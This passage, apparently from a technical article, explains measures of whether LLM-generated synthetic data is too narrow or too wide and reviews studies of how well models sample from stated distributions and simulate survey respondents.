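The table of JS values doesn't show whether the models' answers were too concentrated or too spread out. JS, overlap, total variation and Wasserstein distance are all symmetric, so swapping the real and generated data doesn't change the score. In the five-point example, people's ratings varied and the model gave a 3 in 80% of cases, which is mode collapse. If the two sets of ratings were swapped, the model would be over-dispersed, but the overlap would still be 0.6, the JS 0.174 bits and the Wasserstein distance 0.6. KL and the chi-square divergence do change when the datasets are swapped, but they also change when the average is wrong, so they don't measure spread directly.

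This happens with actual models too. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) had several models answer questions about AI in the role of 10,935 real Europeans. On an index of general attitudes, the standard deviation of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers was 0.54 times that of the real ones, and Grok 4.1 Fast's was 1.33 times. Yet the two models were almost equally far from the real distribution. Claude's Wasserstein distance was 0.221 and Grok's was 0.250, while their KS distances were 0.250 and 0.270. Someone who saw only these distances might try to fix both models in the same way, although Claude's answers needed more variety and Grok's needed less. Distinguishing the two cases requires a measure that shows direction, such as the ratio of standard deviations or the collision ratio.

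## Measuring whether generated data is too narrow or too wide

The simplest way to tell whether generated data is too narrow or too wide is to divide its variance by the variance of the real data. This variance ratio is below 1 when the generated data is too narrow and above 1 when it is too wide. In the five-point example, the real ratings have a variance of 1.2 and the generated ones 0.2, so the ratio is 0.17. Some papers divide standard deviations instead, which gives 0.41 for the same data. The ratios from the European survey on AI, 0.54 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.33 for Grok 4.1 Fast, are standard deviation ratios. The equivalent variance ratios are 0.29 and 1.77.

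Variance can only be calculated for numbers, so it can't be used for categories such as types of insurance or brands of noodles. It also doesn't measure the shape of a distribution. The invented set of heights had exactly the right variance even though its tails were missing.

### Entropy and collisions

Entropy works for any set of categories. It is the average unpredictability of an answer, in bits:

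H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally common answers that would be just as unpredictable.

The collision probability is the chance that two independent draws give the same answer:

C(p) = Σᵢ pᵢ²

The collision probability is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.26 for the real ratings and 0.01 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.66 for the generated ones. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by the human one to get the collision ratio, which is about 2.5 here. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and one below 1 indicates over-dispersion. The inverse of the collision probability, 1/C, is a second effective number of alternatives.

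| | Real ratings | Generated ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Different answers given | 5 | 3 |
| Entropy | 2.12 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Effective alternatives, from entropy | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Collision probability | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Effective alternatives, from collisions | 3.8 | 1.5 |

The two effective numbers differ because squaring the shares gives rare answers very little weight. This also makes the collision ratio poor at detecting missing tails. If a model leaves out a group making up 1% of patients but is otherwise perfect, its collision ratio is at most 1.02.

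Variance and collisions can indicate errors in opposite directions. Suppose a second model answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half. Its variance is 4, more than three times the real variance, which suggests over-dispersion. Its collision probability is 0.5, so the collision ratio is 1.9, which suggests mode collapse. Both are correct, because the model's answers are too far apart and it gives too few distinct ones.

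### Which pairs to compare

Skobelev and colleagues compute the ratio separately for each question and demographic group. Pooling the groups first can hide a complete collapse within each group. Suppose half of women and half of men answer "yes" to a question, but a model has every woman answer "yes" and every man "no". If the groups are the same size, both collision probabilities in the pooled data are 0.5 and the ratio is a perfect 1. Within each group, the model's collision probability is 1 and the ratio is 2.

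Small groups cause another problem. A model's collision probability can be calculated directly from its answer probabilities, but the human one has to come from a limited number of respondents. Squaring the observed shares counts every respondent as agreeing with themselves. With ten people drawn from the real ratings, this gives 0.33 on average instead of 0.26, which would lower the ratio from 2.5 to about 2. Skobelev and colleagues avoid the bias by counting only pairs of different people. If mₐ of m respondents choose answer a, the estimate is

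C = Σₐ mₐ(mₐ − 1) / (m(m − 1))

A collision ratio of 1 doesn't mean that a model's answers match people's answers, so the ratio needs to be reported with a measure of distance. If 80% of people say "yes" and 80% of a model's answers are "no", the ratio is 1. Something like this happened with Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, before Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned it. Its median ratio on the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, was 0.99. Yet for every model and survey they tested, the median total variation distance before fine-tuning was at least 0.318, which means that at least 31.8% of a typical set of answers would have had to change to match the real distribution.

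### Replacing exact matches with similarity

Exact matching treats a 4 and a 5 as no more alike than a 1 and a 5. The kernel version of the collision probability replaces "same or different" with a similarity k between 0 and 1, where identical outputs have a similarity of 1:

Cₖ(p) = average of k(y, y′) over independent pairs of draws from p

For the ratings, a natural choice is k = 1 − |y − y′|/4. The real ratings then have an average similarity of 0.70 and the generated ones 0.91, so the ratio is 1.3 instead of 2.5. The model that answers only 1 or 5 has a ratio of 0.71, which indicates over-dispersion, whereas exact matching gave 1.9. Ratios based on different kernels therefore can't be compared in size, and sometimes not even in whether they are above or below 1.

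Skobelev and colleagues needed a kernel for their programming problems because two complete programs are almost never identical. They removed comments, formatting and variable names, turned each program into a tree of its operations, and counted how many nodes they had to insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other. They then divided this count by the total number of nodes in both trees and subtracted the result from 1 to get the similarity. By this measure, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both of Google's Gemma models wrote less varied ones. However, the human programs were all accepted solutions, whereas the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the extra variety in the Qwen programs may come from mistakes.

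### How KL divergence limits the collision gap

A model that is close enough to the real distribution must also have about the right amount of variety. Skobelev and colleagues prove that for any kernel between 0 and 1,

|Cₖ(p) − Cₖ(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

where p is the real distribution, q is the model's, and KL is in nats. The proof has three steps:

1. Each collision probability is the average of k over pairs of draws. Because k lies between 0 and 1, the two averages can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the real pairs and the model's pairs.
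2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits total variation to the square root of half the KL divergence.
3. The KL divergence between independent pairs is twice the divergence between single draws, so the half cancels.

For example, if KL is 0.04 nats, the gap between the real and model collision probabilities is at most 0.2. If the real one is 0.26, the model's must lie between 0.06 and 0.46, so the model has at least 2.2 effective alternatives. The collision ratio could still be nearly 1.8, so the guarantee is weak unless KL is very small.

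For the original generated ratings, KL is infinite, so the bound is useless. If we add 1 to the count for each of the 100 ratings, KL is 0.47 nats, the bound is 0.68 and the actual gap is 0.36. In practice, the gap tends to be far below the bound. Skobelev and colleagues checked a tighter version of the bound at 150,000 points in artificial text, and the typical error was 14% of the maximum it allowed.

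The bound matters because ordinary training on real examples reduces this same KL divergence, which is why fine-tuning can correct errors in both directions. The bound guarantees very little for long texts, since the divergence adds up over the tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token amounts to 1 nat after 100 tokens, and a limit of 1 on the difference between two probabilities rules nothing out, because they can never differ by more than 1.

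### Are the texts alike?

Two 100-word free-text answers almost never match exactly, so measures of variety in text need some notion of similarity. Most of these measures are reference-free, meaning they compare the generated texts only with one another.

The oldest kind of measure counts shared sequences of words, or n-grams, and self-BLEU is the most common example. BLEU scores a text by how many of its n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each generated text with all the others as its references, then averages the scores. A high score means that the texts are alike, so papers often report 1 minus self-BLEU as diversity. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found no standard implementation and large differences between those in use, so results from different papers may not be comparable. The original code apparently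 included each text among its own references, which makes every dataset look repetitive.

Rewording easily inflates self-BLEU diversity scores. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compare two sets of four sentences about a couple, their dog and a park. The set that mostly rearranged the same sentence scored higher (0.593) than the set with different events, including a couple who left the dog at home (0.486).

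They then tested 12 measures on sets of four sentences whose variety they had changed on purpose. In some sets, they replaced sentences with paraphrases of the remaining ones. In other sets, they shuffled the words or asked for nonsense. GPT-4o judged which of two sets was more diverse, with instructions not to count nonsense as variety. It agreed with trained human annotators 81% of the time.

| Measure | Original sentences | Two paraphrases added | All words shuffled | Agreement with GPT-4o |
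| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-BLEU diversity | 79.5 | 63.3 | 96.8 | 48–53% |
| Vendi score, from embeddings | 2.67 | 2.08 | 2.72 | 73–81% |

Self-BLEU did no better than guessing, which would agree with GPT-4o half the time, mostly because of the damaged sentences. It agreed with GPT-4o in 67–74% of cases among well-formed sets but in only 28–40% among damaged ones, because scrambling the words destroys shared n-grams. On a second dataset, self-BLEU was as accurate as the Vendi score, at 77%.

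### Embeddings and the Vendi score

The better-performing measures in this test use embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors' directions match. The average embedding distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of texts, so it is essentially 1 minus the kernel collision probability.

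An average over pairs can be the same for a few tight clusters of texts as for texts that are widely spread. If one model writes 50 copies each of two unrelated texts, and another writes 100 different texts in which every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the average distance is about 0.5 in both cases.

The Vendi score separates them. It puts the similarities of all n texts in a table, divides by n, and computes the eigenvalues λ of the table, which add up to 1 and behave like the shares of distinct themes. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

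Vendi = exp(−Σᵣ λᵣ ln λᵣ)

The set with 50 copies of each of two texts has a Vendi score of 2, and the set of 100 half-similar texts has a score of about 19. If similarity is measured by exact matching, the eigenvalues are the shares of each answer. The ratings therefore have Vendi scores of 4.4 and 1.9, the same as their effective numbers from entropy in the table above.

The score depends on the embedding model, which may place nearly all texts on one topic close together. Kang and colleagues therefore compare systems only under the same embedding model and compute the score separately for each prompt. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) took the easy precaution of repeating its comparison with five embedding models, and its main conclusions held.

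Computing the score separately for each prompt matters as much for text as for survey answers. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) compared human and generated answers to the same questions. Self-BLEU diversity was 89.2 for people and 79.6 for models, but the average embedding distance was almost the same, at 0.971 and 0.951. They suggest this is because the questions lead to answers with similar content. Another reason is that most pairs of answers in such a sample are to different questions, so the distance mainly reflects the variety of the questions.

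Text length may also distort the scores. The generated answers in that study were three times as long as the human ones, and longer texts have more chances to share an n-gram. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) therefore adjusts its diversity scores for length. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found no systematic relation between length and embedding distance across 15 tasks. For example, answers to maths problems and trivia questions both averaged about 140 words, but their embedding distances were 0.128 and 0.262 respectively. Because this compares different tasks, it doesn't rule out an effect of length within a single task.

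### Clustering by meaning

Another approach, semantic entropy, groups texts that have the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. Rewording a text doesn't affect the result, but the rule for "same meaning" does, much as bin width affects the entropy of binned data. As the rule gets stricter, the texts go from all being in one group to each being in its own, and the entropy rises.

*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that semantic entropy's correlations with self-BLEU and cosine similarity varied between datasets. The paper describes this as expected because the measures capture different things. That may be so, but two measures could equally disagree because one of them is wrong.

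The choice of measure can change which source appears most diverse. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from models under several prompts. The default model was the least diverse on every embedding measure. When the study linked similar ideas into concepts, 98.8% of the human concepts were unique, but the share was even higher for a model with personas and step-by-step reasoning. When it measured each idea's similarity to the average of the others, people's ideas were the most diverse.

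Sample size can also distort scores that divide the number of different meanings by the number of responses. If a model can express only ten meanings, all equally likely, ten responses contain 6.5 different meanings on average, which gives a score of 65%. A hundred responses contain all ten, but the score drops to 10%. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) shows that such a score falls towards zero as the number of responses grows, and instead uses the share of pairs with different meanings. In the example, this share averages 90% at any sample size, because two responses always have a 10% chance of having the same meaning (the collision probability).

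### Are the texts varied in the way real ones are?

Reference-free measures cannot separate sensible variety from nonsense, however refined they are. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for a good measure. Its score should run from 1 for identical texts to n for n entirely different ones, stay the same if the whole dataset is duplicated, ignore the order of the texts, and fall as the texts become more similar. A measure can meet all four conditions and still give a thousand pages of assorted gibberish a top score. In the test by Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, nonsensical sentences had an average embedding distance of 42, against 27 for sensible ones.

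Computing the same score for real texts helps, because it gives a target. Even then, equal scores mean only that the two datasets are equally varied. Maximum mean discrepancy, which Chen and Zhong (2025), in *SYNQUE*, use to rank synthetic datasets, contains the missing piece:

MMD² = average similarity among real texts + average similarity among generated texts − 2 × average similarity between real and generated texts

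The first two terms are the kernel collision probabilities. The third makes the measure reference-based. If real texts are split evenly between topics A and B, and generated texts between C and D, the collision ratio is 1, but MMD² is at its maximum for two datasets with two equally common topics each.

MAUVE is the best-known reference-based measure for text. It embeds all real and generated texts, sorts them together into k clusters, and computes each dataset's share of each cluster. From there it resembles JS divergence. *GUARD* (2025) explains that it compares the real shares P and the generated shares Q with a mixture

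R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

KL(Q‖R) measures how much the model produces text that people would not, and KL(P‖R) measures how much people produce text that the model does not. Varying λ from 0 to 1 traces a curve from these two divergences. MAUVE is the area under that curve, which ranges from near 0 for unrelated datasets to 1 for identical ones. Swapping the datasets leaves the area unchanged, so MAUVE, like JS, doesn't show whether the generated data is too narrow or too wide.

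It has several other weaknesses:

- **Sample size.** Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, found that with the usual number of clusters, one for every ten texts, the score still hadn't settled at 5,000 texts. *RoSE* (2025) found it no better than chance with ten human texts per category.
- **Length.** When Steigerwald and colleagues split their real counselling emails into a short half and a long half, MAUVE between the halves was only 0.060, although all the emails were genuine.
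- **Partial reading.** According to *ACTG-ARL* (2025), the embedding models in some earlier studies read only the first 75 to 256 tokens of each text, and weaker models inflated the score. Kornhardt and colleagues used a different kind of embedding, which comes from the last token, and found the opposite problem. Replacing words at the beginning of the texts with random ones hardly changed the score.

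*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out that two samples from the same source won't necessarily get a MAUVE score of 1. MAUVE, like JS, therefore needs a baseline from comparing random halves of the real data.

A common shortcut is to rate texts one at a time. Many papers report perplexity, which measures how badly a fixed model predicts the generated text (lower counts as better), together with the variety of tokens within each text. Kornhardt and colleagues replaced a growing share of a sample with copies of one text. The token variety didn't change, and the perplexity improved. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) observes that people and language models also miss this repetition when they judge texts singly, because they can't tell from one good text that the others are the same.

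### Precision and coverage

Precision and coverage measure the two kinds of error separately instead of combining them in one number. Precision is the share of generated records that fall within the range of the real data. Coverage is the share of real records that have a generated record nearby.

Suppose customers call a helpline for ten equally common reasons, and three models generate calls. Each model uses its own reasons equally often.

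| Generated calls | Effective alternatives | Collision ratio | Precision | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two of the real reasons | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Two real reasons and eight invented ones | 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All ten real reasons and ten invented ones | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second model's output is exactly as varied as the real calls but misses 80% of them, which only a comparison with real calls can show.

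For data without categories, coverage depends on how "nearby" is defined. The usual method is to draw a circle around each real record that reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) defines coverage as the share of these circles that contain at least one generated record. Requiring only one record is a serious weakness. A model that gives a 3 in 9,960 of 10,000 ratings and each of the other four answers 10 times covers all five answers. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes counting the generated records in each circle instead, up to a limit.

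### Tests against known differences

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity measures on artificial data with known defects. One test removed nine of ten clusters from the generated data, either one at a time or by shrinking all nine together. Only two of the six diversity measures, coverage and one version of recall (a similar measure), behaved correctly in both cases. All six failed another test, in which the real data had two peaks and the generated data had one broad hump across both. All six also missed a large error in one variable when many other variables were correct. This situation is common in survey records, which is a reason to check each variable separately as well.

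When the generated data was far wider than the real data (over-dispersion), two diversity measures gave consistently high scores, one gave consistently low scores, and three failed the test. The researchers accept both high and low scores as defensible, because very wide data covers the whole real range but puts few records where most real ones are. They conclude that none of the measures can establish whether a model is good in absolute terms, and that at best the measures can rank models.

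*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) splits the Wasserstein distance into two parts. The first, the average distance from each generated text to the nearest real one, determines the fidelity score. The second, the extra distance needed to match the proportions of the real data as well, determines the diversity score. Both scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

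The first test used scientific papers and Wikipedia articles with topic labels. In each of ten collections, the reference set covered ten topics and the test sets covered one to ten of them. The diversity score rose with the number of topics in all ten collections, while fidelity barely changed. In a second test, GPT-4.1 wrote variants of school maths problems, starting from 0.1% to 10% of the originals. Datasets built from more starting problems had higher diversity scores, and the scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the accuracy of a small model trained on each dataset. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the score predicts usefulness, because there were only seven datasets and the number of starting problems could have raised both the score and the accuracy. The test does show that the score can detect a narrowing that ordinary clustering missed.

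A low diversity score can mean that the data is too wide as well as too narrow. In the five-point example, the collapsed ratings have a fidelity of 1 and a diversity of 0.61. If we swap the two sets of ratings, so that the model's ratings are too varied, fidelity falls to 0.57 and diversity to 0.33. Any mismatch in proportions lowers the diversity score, including an excess of unusual answers. The variance ratio and the collision ratio are cruder, but they distinguish the two cases.

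## Tests in which the prompt states the correct distribution

A real-world reference distribution can always be disputed, because surveys have sampling error, official statistics go out of date, and researchers disagree about which population a model should match. Researchers can avoid these problems by stating the distribution in the prompt, for example by asking for a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. The target is then exact, and an ordinary computer program can sample from it to show what correct output looks like. If the model's output differs from the target by more than chance would explain, the difference can't be due to an error in the reference.

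### An audit of 11 models

In January 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a large audit of this kind, which tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. The simplest were a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the uniform distribution from 0 to 1, and the normal distribution (the bell curve). The hardest included some with heavy tails, where extreme values are common. For each distribution, they collected 1,000 numbers from every model twice, once in a single response and once through 1,000 separate calls that each asked for one number. A model passed if a significance test at the 1% level found no difference between its numbers and the target.

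When the models wrote all the numbers in one response, the median pass rate was 7%, or one distribution in 15. GPT-4o did best, with six passes, and three models passed none. When the models wrote each number in a separate call, ten of the 11 failed every distribution, and Llama 4 Scout passed only the coin flip.

With 1,000 draws, a fairly small error can make a model fail, but many of these errors were large. The table gives Wasserstein distances for GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. For comparison, the last column gives the distance for a program that always returns the same answer (heads, 0.5 or 0).

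| Target | GPT-4o, one response | GPT-4o, separate calls | GPT-OSS, one response | GPT-OSS, separate calls | Same answer every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin, 70% heads | under 0.001 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

In separate calls, both models seem to have returned heads nearly every time. Their scores slightly exceed 0.30, presumably because the researchers measured the distance from a simulated sample. On the normal distribution, Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Scout had distances of 0.82 and 0.83, slightly worse than a program that always returns 0.

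When generating data in one response, the models passed 11 of 33 attempts at the three simplest distributions, 1 of 44 at the four intermediate ones, and 6 of 88 at the eight hardest. These results only partly support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that models do steadily worse as the distributions get more complex. The models did best on the simplest distributions, but they did no worse on the hardest ones than on the intermediate ones.

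Changing the temperature didn't help much either. The researchers tried values from 0.2 to 1.2 with GPT-4o and Gemma 3, and separate calls still failed in almost every case. Jang and colleagues found a reason in GPT-4o's token scores, which on some targets differed by more than 14 between the two most probable answers. A 70/30 split requires a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The temperature would have to be near 17 to reduce the gap that far, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

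### Why one response does better than separate calls

A model that generates each coin flip in a separate call can produce 70% heads only by giving "heads" a probability of 0.7 every time. If it lists the flips in one response, it can also reach 70% by choosing later flips to balance earlier ones. For example, it can add tails when the list has too many heads, even if its first answer would always be heads.

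Zhao and colleagues found that this correction has limits. They asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 for lists of 50 to 2,000 numbers. On the normal distribution, the distance from the target fell at first, but rose steadily once the lists passed about 1,000 numbers. They attribute the rise to drift, in which small deviations build up because each number depends on the ones before it. The distance also rose slowly with the number of separate calls. Separate calls don't affect one another, so drift can't explain this second rise, which may have been chance variation in those runs.

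Self-correction also means that the draws aren't independent. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for one random digit at a time and listed all its previous digits in the prompt. The ten digits came out about equally often, but the model tended to avoid its most recent choices. In one run printed in the paper, the first ten digits contain each digit once, and so do the next ten. With truly random digits, this would happen about once in 7.6 million runs. When the model wrote 1,024 digits in a single response, the sequence sometimes repeated every ten digits.

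Whether this matters depends on the use. A dataset that needs equal numbers of ten categories may benefit from being more evenly balanced than chance would make it. But a simulation of waiting times or losing streaks would be wrong, because it depends on the order of events. Collecting the data in batches causes another problem. Gu, De and colleagues found that lists of normally distributed numbers always started within a very small range, so a hundred lists of ten numbers would probably vary less than one list of a thousand.

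Zhao and colleagues also asked three models to list pairs of numbers with a correlation of 0.5. When each model listed its pairs in a single response, all three passed a test of the second numbers alone, but none passed when the test included only pairs whose first number was positive.

### People in coats

The audit also included a more realistic task. In separate calls, six models each wrote 1,000 image-generator prompts describing a person wearing a coat. The instructions specified US census shares for gender and ethnicity, normally distributed heights with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, and seven equally likely coat colours. They also stated that about 95% of heights should fall between 149 and 189 cm.

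| | Men | Hispanic people | Standard deviation of height | Most common coat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requested | 49.5% | 20.0% | 10 cm | 14.3% for each colour |
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 0.0% | 3.0 cm | green, 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.4% | 6.0% | 5.6 cm | green, 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.3% | 27.1% | 3.9 cm | red, 39% |
| Llama 3.3 | 31.7% | 6.5% | 0.9 cm | green, 96% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.8% | 42.9% | 1.5 cm | green, 55% |
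| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.3% | 10.3% | 3.9 cm | red, 54% |

The heights varied too little in every model's output. Nearly everyone Llama 3.3 generated was between 170 and 175 cm tall. The errors in gender went in both directions, so no single correction would work for all the models.

The prompt contained one worked example, a Hispanic woman in a blue coat, which may have influenced some of the results. Qwen3 and Llama 4 produced too many women, too many Hispanic people and too many blue coats. The other four models produced too few Hispanic people and almost no blue coats, so copying the example can't be the main cause of the errors.

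The models still mostly failed when the researchers repeated the task with one attribute at a time, so the difficulty of handling four at once does not explain the failures. This test used all the models except GPT-4o, and only one of the 20 combinations of model and attribute passed, DeepSeek on gender. Llama 4 now generated only women, and Llama 3.3 made 98.4% of coats green.

The same thing happened when the models had to write medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and 4.5% at A. This instruction is less clear than the others, because each call produces only one question and a single answer can't be evenly spread.

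### How the number of draws changes the verdict

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do LLMs Play Dice?* that models understand probabilities but struggle to sample from them. They used five common distributions and 100 draws, which the model produced within a single conversation. In a preliminary test with GPT-3.5, the average result was a pass in only one of 20 combinations of distribution, prompt and method. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless read the study as suggesting that leading models can approximate a target distribution, and they contrast their own results with it.

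A test is much easier to pass with 100 draws than with 1,000. At the 1% level, the smallest significant gap in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test is about 0.23 for two samples of 100 draws and 0.073 for two samples of 1,000. A model with a gap of 0.15 would therefore usually pass with 100 draws and nearly always fail with 1,000.

A gap of this size can be a serious error. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B repeated the coat task and gave heights with a standard deviation of 6.2 cm instead of 10 cm. The gap was 0.167, so a model that had lost more than a third of the spread could have passed with 100 draws. Guo and colleagues therefore report the gap itself.

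### Newer models

Guo and colleagues also tested five models from early 2026 on five distributions, using sets of 200 separate calls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gap on every distribution, even though two of the other models were small Qwen models. On the uniform distribution from 0 to 1, its KS gap was 0.717 and its Wasserstein distance was 0.300. A program that returned 0.717 every time would get 0.717 and 0.297, so the model's answers must have been nearly constant. Models from the second half of 2026 may do better, but this comparison gives no reason to expect greater general ability to solve the problem.

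Gu, De and colleagues show how such errors could do harm. They told Gemini models to act as a security guard who inspects one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker can't predict the choice. An attacker should then succeed 75% of the time. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70% of the time and B 30%, and almost never chose A or D. An attacker who targeted the least inspected server would have succeeded 99.9% of the time. The result for Gemini 3.5 Flash was the same.

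Different models often favour the same numbers, which limits the benefit of combining them. Ansari found that 7 was the most common answer when models were asked for a number from 1 to 10 in 28 of 33 combinations of tuned model and test condition. The order of the options can also affect the answers. When Gu, De and colleagues asked for a random choice among five game controls, the most common choice changed after they reordered the list.

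### What a random seed changes

A pseudo-random number generator is an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into numbers with no obvious pattern. The same seed always produces the same numbers. Gu, De and colleagues used these generators to separate the task of finding a source of randomness from the task of turning it into the right distribution.

In the first experiment, each prompt contained a different random number between 0 and 1 and an instruction to use it. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, Qwen3-32B multiplied 0.639 by 7, rounded the result down to 4, and counted from zero to reach purple, the fifth colour. For a normal distribution, it used the random number as a proportion and calculated the value with that proportion of the distribution below it. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the test for random digits, and those with at least 8 billion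 also passed the test for the normal distribution. Without the random number, even the largest model had failed both tests.

In another experiment, the prompt contained a seed and the code of a random number generator, and the model had to work through the code without running it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the correct digit 94.3% of the time and Qwen3-8B 97.5%, but the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B only 21.3%. The models struggled with a generator for the normal distribution, which required multiplying very large numbers. When the model had to choose the seed itself, it kept choosing the same few, so the bias came back.

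Gemini models that could write and run Python still produced repeated results. They called the standard random-number function, but each call started a fresh copy of Python, apparently with the same fixed seed. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the instruction. Calls made at almost the same moment can still get the same seed. The researchers suggest a generator that keeps running between calls, which is easy for a company to provide when it controls its own system.

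Guo and colleagues tried to get randomness from the model itself. An earlier method had the model write a random string and use it as a seed, but these strings are far from random. Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2", and Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters. Guo and colleagues' method has the model write two strings of 16 characters, shuffle each, and compare them position by position. Each position gives 1 if the first string's character comes later in the standard character order than the second's, and 0 otherwise. The 16 results form a binary fraction between 0 and 1. With four characters, for example, the results 1, 0, 1, 1 would give 11/16, or about 0.69.

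If both strings favour the same characters, neither is more likely to have the later one, so most of the bias cancels out. Ties are the exception, because they always count as 0:

P(1) = (1 − C) / 2

Here C is the collision probability of the characters. If a model uses only 29 characters, C is at least 1/29, and the probability of a 1 is at most 48%. For the uniform distribution, the method reduced the KS gap from 0.332 to 0.082 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is within the range of chance for 200 draws. With Claude Opus 4.6, the gap fell from 0.717 to 0.141, which is still larger than chance would explain. In the coat task, a simplified version of the method raised the standard deviation of Qwen3.5-9B's heights from 6.2 to 11.9 cm, replacing mode collapse with mild over-dispersion.

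*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that models were less biased on coin flips when they had to accept or reject a proposed result than when they had to produce one. Some of the randomness then comes from outside the model, as it does with the random number in the prompt.

### Knowing a distribution and sampling from it

A model that can't draw from a distribution may still have accurate information about it. Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts that asked GPT-4o for one draw per call, including prompts with examples and step-by-step reasoning. The average total variation distance was between 0.43 and 0.52. Two prompts that asked for the whole distribution in one response reduced it to 0.03.

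This is limited evidence of knowledge, because the model only had to repeat probabilities given in the prompt. Other results are more convincing. When the researchers changed the target from 70% A and 30% B to 30% A and 70% B, GPT-4o's constant answer changed from A to B. When they asked for 1 half the time and 5 the other half, it always returned 1, so it avoided the excluded numbers 2, 3 and 4 but didn't split its answers equally. The experiments with a random number in the prompt are stronger evidence still, because the model had to calculate values of the normal distribution that weren't in the prompt.

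Small models may lack some of this knowledge. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, which correctly named the type of distribution and its parameters at least 90% of the time for five of six types. But the probabilities it wrote out were as wrong as its draws. Its errors also included over-dispersion. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%, which is a collision ratio of 0.57. Failing to follow a stated distribution therefore doesn't always mean mode collapse.

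These tests are also a limited guide to ordinary synthetic data, where the prompt seldom states the probabilities. A model asked for a typical patient's blood pressure has to rely on its training, and its errors may be larger or smaller than in the tests, or in the opposite direction. Most of the tests repeat one prompt, so they measure only the variation among answers to that prompt. Real projects often use a different persona in each prompt, and exaggerated differences between personas can hide a lack of variation within each one.

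## Simulated survey answers compared with real respondents

Someone who generates survey answers usually can't put the correct distribution in the prompt, because that distribution is what they want to find out. To test whether a model can supply it, researchers repeat a survey that real people have already answered. They turn each respondent's age, income and other traits into a persona, tell the model to answer the questions as that person, and compare the simulated answers, often called a silicon sample, with the real ones. Every simulated respondent has a real counterpart, so both datasets contain the same mix of people.

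### ChatGPT and American voters

In 2023, a team of political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 the profiles of 7,530 people who took part in the American National Election Study (ANES) in 2016 or 2020. The ANES uses "feeling thermometers", on which people rate their feelings towards a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Each profile listed age, race, gender, education, income, marital status, ideology, party and interest in politics. ChatGPT rated 16 groups, including both parties, Muslims and immigrants, 30 times per profile, which produced 3.6 million ratings.

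All the simulated averages were within one standard deviation of the ANES averages, though that is a generous margin of around 20 points on this scale. The order from the best-liked group to the least-liked was largely correct.

The ratings varied too little, especially those of racial and religious groups. The researchers worked out what this would mean for someone planning a survey on how much more warmly Americans rate their own party than the other, a gap that averaged 47.4 points in 2012.

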